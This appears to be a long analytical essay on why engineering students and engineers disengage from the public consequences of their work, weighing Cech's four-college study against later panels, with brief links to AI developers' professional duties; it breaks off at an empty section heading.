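# Why engineers disengage from the social consequences of their work, and what follows for AI safety culture

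## What engineers owe the public, and what disengagement means

In research on engineers, disengagement means treating the social consequences of technical work as unimportant or as someone else's business. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, a 2014 paper by the sociologist Erin Cech, drew attention to the idea by reporting that students at four US colleges came to care less about public welfare over the course of their engineering degrees. Researchers still disagree about how widespread that decline is, what causes disengagement and whether anything reverses it. The same questions now come up about developers of artificial intelligence, whose systems reach very large numbers of people. Most of these developers work without the licenses and binding codes that cover at least part of traditional engineering.

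### The duty in the codes

Most engineering societies' codes of ethics put the public first. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and members of IEEE, the large society for electrical and electronics engineers, pledge the same thing in the same words. "Paramount" matters because engineers have other duties that can conflict with this one. The NSPE code also requires them to act as faithful agents of their employer or client and to keep business information confidential. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment and the result endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". In *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, Schwartz (2017), NSPE's general counsel, admits that such phrases are vague and that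 an engineer who wants to comply may not know which agency to call.

Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, trace the history of engineering codes back to 1912, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers made protecting the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation. Engineers owed the public little more than to explain engineering fairly and discourage exaggeration. By 1977, the code that most major US societies had adopted, at least in part, put the public's safety, health and welfare first in its list of duties.

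ABET, the body that accredits engineering degrees in the United States, reviews programs against seven abilities that graduates should have. Two of the seven in its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) concern the public. Graduates must be able to design solutions that take account of public health, safety and welfare, along with cultural, social and environmental factors. They must also be able to recognize their ethical and professional responsibilities and to weigh the effects of engineering on society when they make a judgment. Because both are abilities, a program can meet the standard by showing that its students know how to weigh the social effects of a design, without showing that they care about those effects or will act on them in a job.

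Students also learn things that accreditors don't list, through professional socialization, the process of taking on a profession's values and habits along with its skills. In an interview for PE Magazine's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), Cech recalled bringing questions about access and equality from sociology courses into engineering classes, where the professor and the other students found them "really odd". A student probably needs only a few reactions like that to learn what counts as an engineering question. Students could just as well learn to ask about safety through the same process.

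### Why a profession would owe the public anything

Cech argues that engineers' responsibilities come from their monopoly. Their social and legal control over a whole area of life leaves lay people relying on them to watch for danger. This is close to what Luegenbiehl and Davis call the "contract with society" view, in which society grants a profession income and prestige and the profession accepts restraints in exchange. They think this view is inadequate, partly because it does not explain why the early codes had so many rules about how engineers should treat one another, which the public had little reason to care about.

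Luegenbiehl and Davis prefer to see a code as a contract among professionals. They argue that if engineers did not generally put public safety first, an engineer asked to do something profitable that endangered others could refuse only as a private person, and her employer could replace her with someone who had no such qualms. If putting safety first is part of being an engineer, she can refuse as an engineer and expect her colleagues to back her up. Each engineer therefore has a reason to want all the others to follow the rule. If she objects that she never promised to follow it, the profession's reply, according to Davis in *Ethics and engineering*, is that she committed herself when she claimed to be an engineer.

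Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge that this argument works only if engineers mostly follow the code. If they don't, the code has no force and each engineer is back to relying on her private judgment. So evidence about how much engineers care about the public bears on how strong the duty is, as well as on how well they fulfill it.

Schwartz points out that a doctor's primary obligation is to the patient and a lawyer's is to the client, whereas an engineer's is to the public. This creates a further complication that doctors and lawyers mostly avoid, because the public does not usually pay the engineer's salary.

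### How computing and machine learning differ

Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI development is not a formal profession, and that private-sector developers have no duty to the public comparable to a doctor's duty to a patient. Companies and their employees answer mainly to shareholders. Developers also come from many disciplines with different norms, and they may never see the effects of their design choices. When something goes wrong, it can rarely be traced to one person.

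NCEES, the council that runs the engineering licensing exams in the United States, introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after April 2019. The first five sittings drew 81 candidates in total. Software engineers can still take the computer engineering exam, and Aaron Collins, an engineering dean who serves on IEEE-USA's licensure committee, urges them to do so. But they don't need to pass it to write and ship software.

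The contrast between engineers and machine learning researchers is easy to overstate. Most engineers hold no license, according to Luegenbiehl and Davis, and engineering societies generally do not enforce their codes. NSPE complains that many states have written exemptions into their engineering licensing laws. The contrast is greatest for licensed engineers who sign and seal plans, since they can lose their license for approving work outside their competence. An unlicensed engineer in a factory is in much the same position as a machine learning researcher.

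Computing has its own code of ethics, from the Association for Computing Machinery, which treats the public good as the primary consideration. ACM (2018) calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. ACM wrote the code to guide everyone in computing, but requires only its members to commit to it. Under the ACM enforcement procedures, anyone who suspects a member of a violation can file a complaint, typically within 180 days, but ACM cannot expel a developer who never joined.

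Computing degrees also have a requirement, though a somewhat looser one. ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* calls for judgment based on legal and ethical principles and requires the curriculum to cover the effects of computing on individuals, organizations and society. The general criteria for bachelor's degrees do not mention public health, safety or welfare. CSAB, a computing education body, reported that ABET's computing commission approved a proposal in July 2026 to add the responsible use of AI to the required topics. ABET will not take final action on it before fall 2027.

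### Concern, responsibility, recognition and action

Studies of disengagement measure at least four different things, and a case that Cech described to PE Magazine helps to distinguish them. Researchers in a computer science lab were designing face-recognition software to help autistic children learn which emotions go with which facial movements. When some high school students toured the lab, several couldn't get the software to work. One said it didn't work on Black people, and he was right. Everyone in the lab was white, and nobody had thought to try it on anyone with darker skin.

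*Public-welfare concern* is how much a person says the safety, health and well-being of the public matter to them, personally or in their work. An engineer on a team like this one may have plenty of it, since she is building a tool for autistic children.

She may still not *accept responsibility*, that is, believe that the consequences are partly hers to deal with. Perhaps she thinks that deciding who the product should work for is the manager's job. A master's student whom Cech and Finelli interviewed for *Training Watchdog Engineers* took a broader version of this position, saying that engineering is "neutral" and that what matters is how humans use technology.

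Or she may accept responsibility for every user but fail to *recognize the problem*, because all the faces in her test set look like the faces in the lab. This seems to be roughly what happened in the real case. Even after the visitors arrive and she learns that the product fails for some users, she may believe that the problem is hers to fix and still not *act*, perhaps because the release date is a week away or she doesn't know whom to tell.

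Cech and Finelli draw similar distinctions, asking whether engineers recognize their responsibilities, know how to intervene, and are willing to do so. The second question is a useful addition because someone can want to act without knowing how. In their pilot survey of employed US engineers, fewer than a quarter had been trained in their responsibilities to public welfare as part of their engineering education.

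An engineer with no interest in the public might still fix the software because a customer's contract demands it or because a test blocks the release. So a workplace rule could change what people do without changing what they care about, and an ethics course could do the reverse.

Most of the research relies on self-report, which measures concern fairly directly but action poorly. A cross-sectional survey questions people once, so if seniors show less concern than freshmen, the two groups may have differed from the start. A panel study questions the same people repeatedly over time, so it can show change, but it cannot by itself show what caused the change, and the people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

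### What disengagement is not

If the face-recognition tool goes on sale with the flaw still in it, the engineer's disengagement is only one possible explanation.

She may not have known about the flaw. This is the trickiest case, because disengagement can cause ignorance. In what Cech calls a culture of disengagement, engineers share habits and assumptions that make ethics and the public's welfare peripheral to the job and separate from "real" engineering. A team that thinks this way is less likely to ask who its users are, and so less likely to find out that the product fails for some of them.

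She may also have known about the flaw and disagreed about what to do. Suppose she argues that releasing the tool now, with a clear warning, would help more children than holding it back for a year. Her colleagues might think this is unfair to the children the tool doesn't work for. Whoever is right, she has thought about the social consequences. A questionnaire that counts only one answer as caring about the public would misclassify her.

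An engineer's silence is weak evidence about what she cares about, because she may have already objected and lost, or may fear the consequences of objecting. Most engineers work in industry and government, Schwartz writes, and many have managers with no technical training. Going over a manager's head is risky. Herkert (2004) reports in *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies* that engineers who blow the whistle often face demotion, firing or blacklisting, and that their professional societies have an uneven record of helping them. IEEE's ethics committee set up a hotline in 1996 to advise professionals on ethical matters, and some callers reported design and testing flaws that could have endangered the public. The society's executive committee suspended the hotline in 1997, after less than a year. IEEE later barred the ethics committee from advising individuals at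 all, even though its code still committed members to support colleagues who follow it.

Disengagement is also broader than moral disengagement, psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for conduct that violates their own standards.

### Personal conduct and collective effects

Herkert separates microethics, which concerns individuals and relations within the profession, from macroethics, which concerns the profession's collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology. Honestly reporting that emotion-reading software fails on darker skin is a matter of microethics. Macroethics covers whether schools should use such software on children at all, which honest testing cannot settle.

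Herkert notes that engineering ethics has traditionally concentrated on personal conduct, and the wording of the NSPE code fits that description. Engineers "shall" disclose conflicts of interest and not falsify their qualifications, but they "are encouraged" to adhere to the principles of sustainable development. An engineer could therefore be scrupulous about test results and gifts from suppliers while giving no thought to what the technology does to society. A study that asks only about professional integrity would miss this indifference.

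### Safety culture

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs and practices that determine how an organization treats hazards, bad news and people who raise concerns. It includes the attitudes of individual engineers, but it also depends on who has to approve a decision, whether an objection stops the work, and what happens afterwards to the person who objected.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a good example of why attitudes are not enough. According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, met the day before the launch and unanimously recommended against it. They worried about the O-rings, the seals between the booster segments, which tended to erode in flight and had eroded most on the coldest previous launch. The forecast was now close to freezing, and the company had done almost no testing below 40°F.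 Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, agreed with his engineers.

The engineers cared, took responsibility, saw the problem and spoke up. The Space Center also had a sensible rule against launching without the technical people's approval. But it wanted to launch, and pressed Thiokol to reconsider. Lund repeated his objections at first, but changed his mind after his boss, Jerald Mason, asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. An O-ring failed during lift-off the next morning, and all seven astronauts died. The trouble was that a single executive could reverse the engineers' objection, under pressure from a customer whose contract had earned the company $150 million in profits. A survey of attitudes among Thiokol's engineers that week would probably have found little to worry about.

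## The four-college study that found concern falling

The claim that engineering students come to care less about the public comes mainly from one panel study. In a conference paper, *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) reported early results from 245 students. Her 2014 article covers 326 students from the same colleges and adds a survey after graduation. In both, she argues that students' concern fell during college, partly because their programs put little emphasis on ethics. The evidence that concern fell is much stronger than the evidence about why it fell.

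### The students and the questions

The students took part in FuturePaths, a project funded by the National Science Foundation to study how people become engineers and whether they stay. The project invited everyone who entered four Massachusetts colleges in 2003: MIT; Olin, which teaches only engineering; Smith, a women's college; and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, a large public university. Students filled in web surveys every year for four years, and Cech's figures on public welfare come from these surveys. The researchers also collected student diaries, interviewed faculty and visited classrooms, according to Dizikes (2012), *Study: Female students wary of the engineering workplace*.

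These were not typical engineering students, and Cech acknowledges that the mix of colleges does not match national enrollment. MIT supplied 36% of the 2010 sample and 55% of the 2014 sample. The other three colleges contributed slightly fewer students in 2014 than in 2010, so all the growth in the sample came from MIT. Women made up 43% of the students in 2010 and 47% in 2014.

The surveys measured students' concern for public welfare in two ways. Students rated how important three things were to "a successful career": understanding how people use machines, understanding what technology leads to, and an engineer's professional and ethical responsibilities. They also rated how important it was to them personally to improve society, be active in their community, promote racial understanding and help others in need. Cech averaged the personal ratings into a scale she calls social consciousness.

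The study measures students' concern for public welfare. Its question on professional and ethical responsibilities may also hint at whether they accept responsibility, but no question covered whether they could spot a hazard or what they would do about one.

### What fell, and by how much

The 2010 paper gives averages for each question. It compares the first and third years for the career questions, and the first and fourth years for the personal ones.

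| Question (2010 paper, 245 students) | Scale | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career: professional and ethical responsibilities | 1–5 | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Career: understanding the consequences of technology | 1–5 | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Career: understanding how people use machines | 1–5 | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Personal: improving society | 1–4 | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
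| Personal: being active in my community | 1–4 | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
| Personal: promoting racial understanding | 1–4 | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
| Personal: helping others in need | 1–4 | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |

(The paper's text gives the personal questions a four-point scale, though its table of results has five points.)

Every average rating fell, but by very different amounts. The rating for professional and ethical responsibilities, the item closest to the duty in the engineering codes, fell by about a tenth of a point and stayed above 4 out of 5. The largest drop was for understanding how people use machines, which is as much about good product design as about public welfare.

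The career questions are also ambiguous. They are about what makes a career successful, so a student who spent a summer at an engineering firm and concluded that employers reward other things might give a lower rating while caring as much as before. The personal questions avoid this problem, but they don't mention engineering, and a student could have less time for her community in her fourth year without becoming a more careless engineer.

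In the 2014 article, Cech reports statistically significant declines in all four of her measures (the three career questions and the social consciousness scale). She told the news site Quartz that the two that dropped most were again understanding consequences and understanding how people use machines. Average social consciousness fell from 2.940 to 2.737. The margins of error around those averages don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues looked for the same drop at four other universities and didn't find it. Their 2024 paper, *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, reprints Cech's two averages alongside their own.

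The fall of 0.2 is still small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation of students' scores. Each score is the average of four answers, so the same fall would result if four in five students lowered just one answer by one step.

The first survey may also have come too late to measure students' views when they arrived. According to Rice University's press release, *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013), students took the surveys each spring. If that includes the first year, they had already spent at least a semester in college, and the study would have missed any change before then.

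### After graduation

Cech surveyed students again 18 months after they graduated, but only those who had gone into engineering jobs, she told PE Magazine. Their concern had not recovered. According to Howland and colleagues, the 2014 results showed that graduates' beliefs were stable or slightly lower once they were working full time.

This counts against the idea that students set these questions aside while they struggle through their coursework and return to them when real people use what they build. But 18 months is early in a career, when most engineers are probably still working on small parts of other people's designs. The follow-up also leaves out graduates who took jobs outside engineering, so it cannot show whether their concern recovers.

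### The claim that programs caused the decline

People change between the ages of 18 and 22 for reasons unrelated to their major. Cech mentions roommates, campus life and classes outside engineering. To separate the effect of engineering programs from these influences, she asked students how important three things were to their program: ethical and social issues, a broad education in the humanities and social sciences, and the policy implications of engineering. Students answered on a scale from 1 (very unimportant) to 4 (very important), and she averaged the answers to measure how much each student thought the program emphasized these things. She asked students instead of professors because professors may believe they are getting a message across when they aren't.

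Emphasis averaged 2.94 in the first year and 2.82 in the third, just below "somewhat important". The technical items, such as foundations in math and science, averaged between 3.24 and 3.76. Cech calls this a lack of emphasis on ethics, though "less emphasis than on technical subjects" describes the numbers better. The rating for ethical and social issues by itself rose slightly, from 2.81 to 2.95, over the two years in which the career ratings fell.

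Cech then used regressions to estimate how much students' answers varied with their ratings of their program, after allowing for gender and college. Students who saw more emphasis on ethics in their first year scored higher on both the career and the personal questions two or three years later. Similarly, Cech's 2014 results show that for each extra point of emphasis students saw on ethical and social issues, they later rated understanding the consequences of technology about a third of a point higher.

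That pattern could appear even if the programs had no effect on students. A student who arrives caring about ethics may notice mentions of it in lectures that her classmates forget. She would rate the program's emphasis on ethics higher and also score higher on concern in her fourth year, because she cared more from the start.

The 2010 paper's regressions on change are more informative, because they test whether students who saw more emphasis *changed* less. Higher emphasis went with a smaller drop on both scales, and the relationships were statistically significant. But after a correction for the number of factors in the model, emphasis, gender and college together explained only about 4% of the differences in how much students changed on the career scale and 6% on the social consciousness scale (adjusted R-squared of 0.044 and 0.056).

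The results for individual questions fit the theory even less well. Concern with understanding how people use machines fell the most, but the amount of emphasis students saw had no detectable relationship with that fall. Concern for professional and ethical responsibilities fell slightly more among students who saw more emphasis, although this result was not statistically significant.

Cech could still be right despite the low R-squared, which describes differences between students. If all four programs had lowered everyone's concern by the same amount, emphasis would explain none of those differences. But the regressions could not support her in that case either, because they show which students' concern fell more, not why the average fell. If the coefficients are in scale points, as their sizes suggest, a student who gave her program the highest rating for emphasis would still have dropped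 by about 0.27 on the career scale, compared with 0.46 for the average student. The highest rating would have been enough to cancel the drop in social consciousness.

### Whether emphasis measures the program or the student

The regressions control for college, so they mostly compare students at the same college who disagreed about how much it emphasized ethics. Some of these students were in different majors and probably did receive different amounts of emphasis. But others must have attended the same lectures and rated the emphasis differently, so the score partly measures the students themselves.

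One of Cech's 2014 results adds to this suspicion. Students who thought their program emphasized writing skills also gave higher ratings later to understanding the consequences of technology, and the relationship was almost exactly as strong as it was for an emphasis on ethical and social issues (0.346 and 0.348). Perhaps programs that teach writing are also broader in other ways, which is roughly Cech's view. Or some students may give high ratings to everything on the survey, including their program.

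Comparing whole colleges avoids some of this difficulty, since a college's average depends less on any one student's outlook, but the results don't favor the causal claim. The colleges differed in how strongly they emphasized ethics and related subjects, but according to UNC Charlotte's summary of the 2014 article, stronger emphasis did not readily lead to greater concern among students. Smith students did rate professional and ethical responsibilities about half a point higher than MIT students at the later survey. Otherwise the colleges looked much alike. *Linking personal and professional social responsibility development to microethics and macroethics* (Schiff, Logevall and colleagues, 2020) cites the article as finding declines regardless of gender, race, family income or type of college.

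Cech's explanation is that engineering programs have to look legitimate to accreditors and others, which pushes even innovative ones toward the traditional model. She also blames the culture of disengagement in engineering as a whole. This could be true, but it moves the cause from the emphasis of particular programs, which she measured, to something all four colleges shared, so the study could not compare colleges with and without it.

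### The students who saw emphasis fall

In the 2010 paper, Cech also found that students whose ratings of emphasis fell between the first and third years scored higher on social consciousness in their fourth year, particularly on improving society, promoting racial understanding and helping others in need. This is the opposite of what we would expect if weak emphasis lowers concern.

She interprets this as resistance. Some students notice that their program neglects ethics, and noticing this helps them keep the values they arrived with. She adds that these students may leave engineering after their training.

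This explanation is too flexible, though such students surely exist. If low emphasis reduces concern and falling emphasis helps preserve it, the theory can fit almost any result. The finding may also come from how the change in emphasis was calculated. It is the third-year rating minus the first-year rating, so students who gave high ratings in their first year had the most room to come down. Those students also tended to score higher on social consciousness later, as the main regressions had already found. Cech's model of the change did not control for the first-year rating, so it cannot distinguish resistance from this effect. Students who care more may also be harder to please, and lower their ratings as they learn what their programs are missing.

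### Students outside engineering, and students who left

Quartz's *Learning engineering can make you forget how to be nice* identified a bigger problem, the lack of a control group of students in other subjects. If history majors also became less interested in helping others between 2003 and 2007, engineering education would be an unlikely cause. Everyone in the study started college in the same year, so the data can't separate the effects of growing older, moving through a degree and living through those particular years. By Dizikes's figures, FuturePaths did track several hundred students outside engineering programs, so a comparison might have been possible if those students answered the same questions.

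Cech accepted the point in remarks to IEEE Spectrum that UMBC, a university in Maryland, reproduces. She said the decline might just be "a general development of cynicism of young adults", but that it would still be a problem if engineering education did nothing to counteract it. That is a fair criticism of programs that promise to produce socially responsible engineers, but it is much weaker than the 2010 paper's claim that the lack of emphasis is "causally related" to the decline. A college would need to know the cause before acting, because changing its engineering courses makes sense if they are responsible but might achieve very little if young adults in general become more cynical.

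The 2010 paper also excludes everyone who left engineering. Excluding them can't have produced the decline, because they are missing from the first-year averages as well as the later ones. But the results describe only those who stayed. If the most committed students tend to leave, the graduating class as a whole has lost more concern than these averages suggest.

Bielefeldt (2017), in *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, examined whether the most socially committed students were more likely to leave engineering at a large public university. Among 122 students who started in 2011, 45% of those with the strongest sense of social responsibility had left engineering five years later, compared with 28% of the rest. The gap was not statistically significant. It was smaller among students who started in 2012 and 2014, and slightly reversed among those who started in 2015, whom Bielefeldt had followed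 for only three semesters. In an earlier interview study she describes, 70% of the most socially motivated students left, compared with 17% of the others, but the first group had only ten students. The most committed students may well leave more often, but this evidence is too weak to show by how much.

The students who switched to other majors could have served as a rough comparison group, because they began in the same programs at the same time. If their concern had stayed the same after they switched, Cech's causal claim would look much more plausible.

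### How the finding grew in the retelling

Among students who stayed in engineering at these four colleges, average concern fell on every measure, and it had not recovered among those in engineering jobs 18 months after graduation. Because the study followed the same people, the fall is not just a difference between one year's intake and another's. Cech told PE Magazine that the study was a starting point and that its sample was too small for it to be the final word.

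By then she had softened her wording about cause. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Cech (2014) "Culture of disengagement in engineering education?"*, quotes a passage from the 2014 article that says students leave less committed "partly as a result" of the culture in their programs. Glessmer's own summary is that students "are trained to be less interested in public welfare".

Others went further. EdTech Magazine's *How Technology Creates a "Culture of Disengagement"* (2013) said that a STEM education "makes college students cynical", although the study covered only engineers, not biologists or mathematicians. Quartz wrote that engineering students were learning to care less about their fellow human beings, and didn't mention the lack of a control group until its last paragraph. A University of Colorado Boulder page (2022) cites Cech for the claim that students "almost entirely drop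 their ethical priorities", but in her 2010 data, the importance of professional and ethical responsibilities fell from 4.31 to 4.19.

Academic writers have mostly avoided exaggerating the size of the effect, but they have generalized it beyond the students studied. Schiff and colleagues open their abstract with the claim that "research shows that prosocial attitudes decline during undergraduate engineering education", without specifying which undergraduates. Cech was more careful in an interview for the University of Notre Dame's *Cultivating Public Responsibility in Engineering Students* (2021), limiting the finding to "a sample of students at four institutions".

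In a more recent essay for The Conversation on whether engineers are ready for AI's ethical problems, Cech and a co-author cite the study among their reasons for concern about the next generation. They also draw on newer interviews with more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. These interviews are more directly relevant, because the students in the 2014 article had started college in 2003 and no one asked them about AI.

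## Later student studies that found stable or mixed attitudes

Researchers who looked at other colleges for the decline Cech reported have mostly not found it. Howland and colleagues, who came closest to repeating her study, followed engineering students at four other US universities and found that the students' concern for the public barely changed. A smaller panel study at Georgia Tech found a decline on one of its three measures. There is also some evidence that students already differ in how much they care about social questions when they arrive.

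### Four universities, 2015 to 2019

Howland and colleagues surveyed first-semester students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue in September and October 2015. They surveyed the same students two years later and again in early 2019, near the end of the fourth year. The early start is an advantage over Cech's surveys, which probably missed the first months of college.

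The study's main weakness is that only 226 of the 757 students who answered the first survey answered all three. Of those 226, 177 were from Mines or Purdue and just 16 were from Arizona State. Many Brigham Young students left for church missions of 18 or 24 months, which made them ineligible for the later surveys. Students who quit engineering also dropped out of the sample, as they did in Cech's study. The students who answered all three surveys had about the same scores on the first one as those who didn't.

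On all three surveys, students rated the importance of seven considerations in engineering work. Health and safety had the highest average rating each time, followed by technical and then ethical considerations, and social considerations always came last. Environmental concerns rose from sixth place to fourth, while manufacturability fell from fourth to sixth. Howland and colleagues suggest that "social" may have been too vague to be rated as highly as the other six, which seems reasonable. A student worried about a bridge collapsing would give a high rating to "health and safety" rather than "social". But engineers who are careful about safety and never ask whether anyone needs the bridge would produce the same ranking.

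Students also became more willing to accept responsibility. By 2019, more of them rejected the statement that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more rejected the idea that surprising and risky uses of new technologies are "completely the responsibility of people who use them". Both shifts count against disengagement. However, students' views on whether an engineer's first duty is to the public didn't change significantly. The statement about risky uses gives social networking websites as its example, and those companies received a lot of bad press between 2015 and 2019, so students may have learned this from the news rather than from their professors.

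Total scores for moral disengagement hardly changed, at 48.7, 47.7 and 48.4 on a scale from 24 to 120, although three of the eight subscales moved in different directions. These scores are weaker evidence about engineering than the term "moral disengagement" suggests, because the scale's 24 statements are about fighting, petty theft, gossip and insults ("Insults don't really hurt anyone"), and none mentions engineering. Someone could reject all 24 and still think that a product's effects on society are someone else's responsibility.

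The last measure was a test of eight multiple-choice questions on professional ethics. The average score rose from 5.57 to 5.91. In one question, a consulting engineer learns that a chemical leak from her client's planned plant, though unlikely, would pollute the local water much more than earlier estimates predicted. The client tells her to leave this out of a public presentation. The answer marked correct is to end her contract, and a student who would tell the public anyway gets no credit. So the test measures whether students know the expected answers, not whether they care about the people who drink the water.

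Howland and colleagues' data don't really support their conclusion that ethics teaching is having a positive effect. They had no comparison group outside engineering, and a gain of a third of a question over four years could come from growing up. They are more cautious elsewhere, and say they did not find particularly strong commitments to public welfare either.

### How far apart the two studies are

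Howland and colleagues also built a version of Cech's social consciousness scale from four questions nearly identical to hers. For example, "volunteering in my community" replaced "being active in my community". For this comparison they used the 278 students who answered both the first and the last survey.

| | First year (standard error) | Fourth year (standard error) | Change | Standardized change |
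|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cech, 326 students | 2.940 (0.038) | 2.737 (0.049) | −0.203 | −0.26 |
| Howland and colleagues, 278 students | 2.971 (0.036) | 2.952 (0.036) | −0.019 | −0.03 |

The standardized change is the change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely students' scores are spread. The standard deviation is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the sample size. For Cech's students, it is 0.69 in the first year and 0.88 in the fourth, or about 0.79 when pooled, so the change of −0.203 becomes a standardized change of −0.26. For Howland and colleagues' students, the standard deviation is 0.60 in both years, and the standardized change is −0.03.

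If one study finds a significant decline and another doesn't, they may still agree, because the second could be too small to detect the decline. The better test is whether the two changes differ from each other, and here they differ by 0.184 points. If we treat the first-year and fourth-year surveys as if different people had answered them, the standard error of each change is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 0.062 for Cech and 0.051 for Howland and colleagues. Combining those in the same way gives a standard error of 0.080 for the difference. The gap is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 2% of the time.

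That calculation probably understates the disagreement, because the same students answered both times. People who score high once tend to score high again, so the estimated change is more precise than the formula implies. Howland and colleagues report a p-value of 0.560 for their change, which implies a standard error of about 0.033 instead of 0.051. In Cech's regressions, the link between first-year and fourth-year scores implies a correlation of roughly 0.4, which would cut her standard error to about 0.048. With these figures, the gap grows to about 3.2 standard errors.

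Two other assumptions could make the gap look bigger than it is. One is that both studies used the same scale. Howland and colleagues used four points, but Cech describes her scale as having four points in some places and five in others. If hers had five, it is safer to compare the standardized changes, which differ by about 1.9 standard errors if the waves are independent and about 2.8 if they are paired. The other assumption is that each student is an independent draw. Each study drew its students from only four colleges, and students at the same college share professors, friends and campus controversies.

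Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between these two groups of students, but eight colleges are too few to predict what would happen at another college. Howland and colleagues' study was large enough to detect a decline like the one Cech found. Their results are consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.08 to a rise of about 0.05, while Cech found a drop of 0.2.

### Why the results might differ

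Cech's students started college in 2003, and Howland and colleagues' students started in 2015. Answers to the question about promoting racial understanding suggest that this twelve-year gap matters. That question accounted for 44% of the total decline across the four personal questions in Cech's 2010 figures, but the importance of promoting racial understanding rose among the later students. Howland and colleagues point out that their study spanned the 2016 presidential election and an intense national debate about race and social justice. But scores on Cech's other three questions also fell, by 0.16 on average, so the politics of race can't be the whole explanation.

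The colleges also differed. More than half of Cech's students attended MIT, whereas most of Howland and colleagues' students attended two public universities. Cech found no significant differences among her colleges in how much social consciousness changed, which seems to count against the choice of colleges as an explanation. However, only about 44 of her students attended the University of Massachusetts, the one public university in her sample. In her regression, they finished an estimated 0.17 points above similar MIT students who had started with the same score. This gap is almost as large as the average decline, so they may hardly have changed. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.11, so they may also have declined as much as everyone else.

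The gender mix of the two samples makes the gap more puzzling. In Cech's regression, women's social consciousness declined less than men's, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If that difference is real, the later sample should have shown a larger decline, because women made up 35% of it, compared with 47% of Cech's.

Better ethics teaching might explain the difference from Cech's findings, but Howland and colleagues' results don't show whether teaching improved after Cech's students started college, or whether students who got more ethics teaching changed differently. ABET's main push for ethics came with criteria published in 1998, five years before Cech's students started college (Schiff, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development*).

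Finally, the students who kept answering may have been unusual. Both studies relied on volunteers, and a student who has lost interest in ethics is probably less likely to spend half an hour on a survey about it for a $10 gift card. Howland and colleagues checked that dropouts had similar scores at the start, but this can't rule out the bias, because dropouts' attitudes may have changed afterwards. The bias would have to be large to hide an average decline of 0.2 across all 757 students, though, because the 479 missing from the comparison would have had to decline by about 0.3, or half a standard deviation.

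The period and the choice of colleges seem the most likely explanations for the different findings, but the two studies differed in both, so it is hard to separate their effects.

### Other panels

The Georgia Tech panel shows that the later period cannot fully explain the stable attitudes found in other studies. Schiff and colleagues surveyed students a month before they started college in 2017 and again in the spring of 2021. Of the 845 who answered the first survey, 124 were in the final sample, and 59% of those were engineers. Students' awareness of social problems hardly changed (6.14 to 6.10 on a seven-point scale), and neither did their appreciation of the social side of professional work (6.39 to 6.40). But "professional connectedness", the sense of an obligation to help others through one's profession, fell from 5.65 to 5.43, or about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which is slightly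 more than the decline Cech found.

Schiff and colleagues also asked students to place ten stones in eight buckets to show what mattered in choosing a career. The salary bucket gained an average of 0.39 stones over the four years. They read this as a growing emphasis on salary compared with helping others, but the bucket for helping others also gained a statistically insignificant 0.15 stones, so the stones added to salary must have come from the other six buckets.

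The interviews with 19 students may be more informative than the averages. Thirteen had developed a stronger sense of social responsibility, though for ten of them the change was small and mostly meant knowing about more social problems. Students also tended to lose confidence that they could do anything about these problems, some after a summer internship. One computer science student had become more cynical about the tech industry and her ability to influence it, and expected to keep social causes to side projects and volunteering. A single attitude score could easily show no change for students like her, who recognize more problems than they used to but expect to act on fewer of them at work.

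The decline in professional connectedness may have come late. *The impact of community engagement on undergraduate social responsibility attitudes* (Schiff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported results for 128 students from the same entering class, though not necessarily the same individuals, after two years. Their professional connectedness had fallen only from 5.52 to 5.47. The final two years included the job search and the Covid-19 pandemic, so coursework is only one of several possible causes of a later decline. Students who did more community service during the first two years grew more in social responsibility, even after allowing for their attitudes before college. But students whose concern is growing for some other reason are also more likely to volunteer, so the service may not have caused the growth.

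In the largest study, Finelli, Harding and their colleagues surveyed 3,914 engineering undergraduates at 18 US institutions, and 450 of them answered again two years later, according to Howland and colleagues. Whether the students seemed to improve depended on the measure. Their ethical reasoning improved on a standard test that asks people which considerations matter most in a series of dilemmas, but their knowledge of engineering ethics didn't improve meaningfully. They volunteered more, but they also became more likely to cheat.

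Canney and Bielefeldt surveyed civil, environmental and mechanical engineering students at five institutions, receiving 1,000 responses at the start of an academic year and 698 at the end. Among the students they followed over time, 57% showed no significant change in their sense of social responsibility, 23% declined and 20% increased. Many students can therefore change even when the average stays flat. Those who declined had started with higher scores, so some of the decline is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be lower next time even if nothing has changed. A student's decline isn't necessarily evidence of a culture that causes it.

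### What students bring with them

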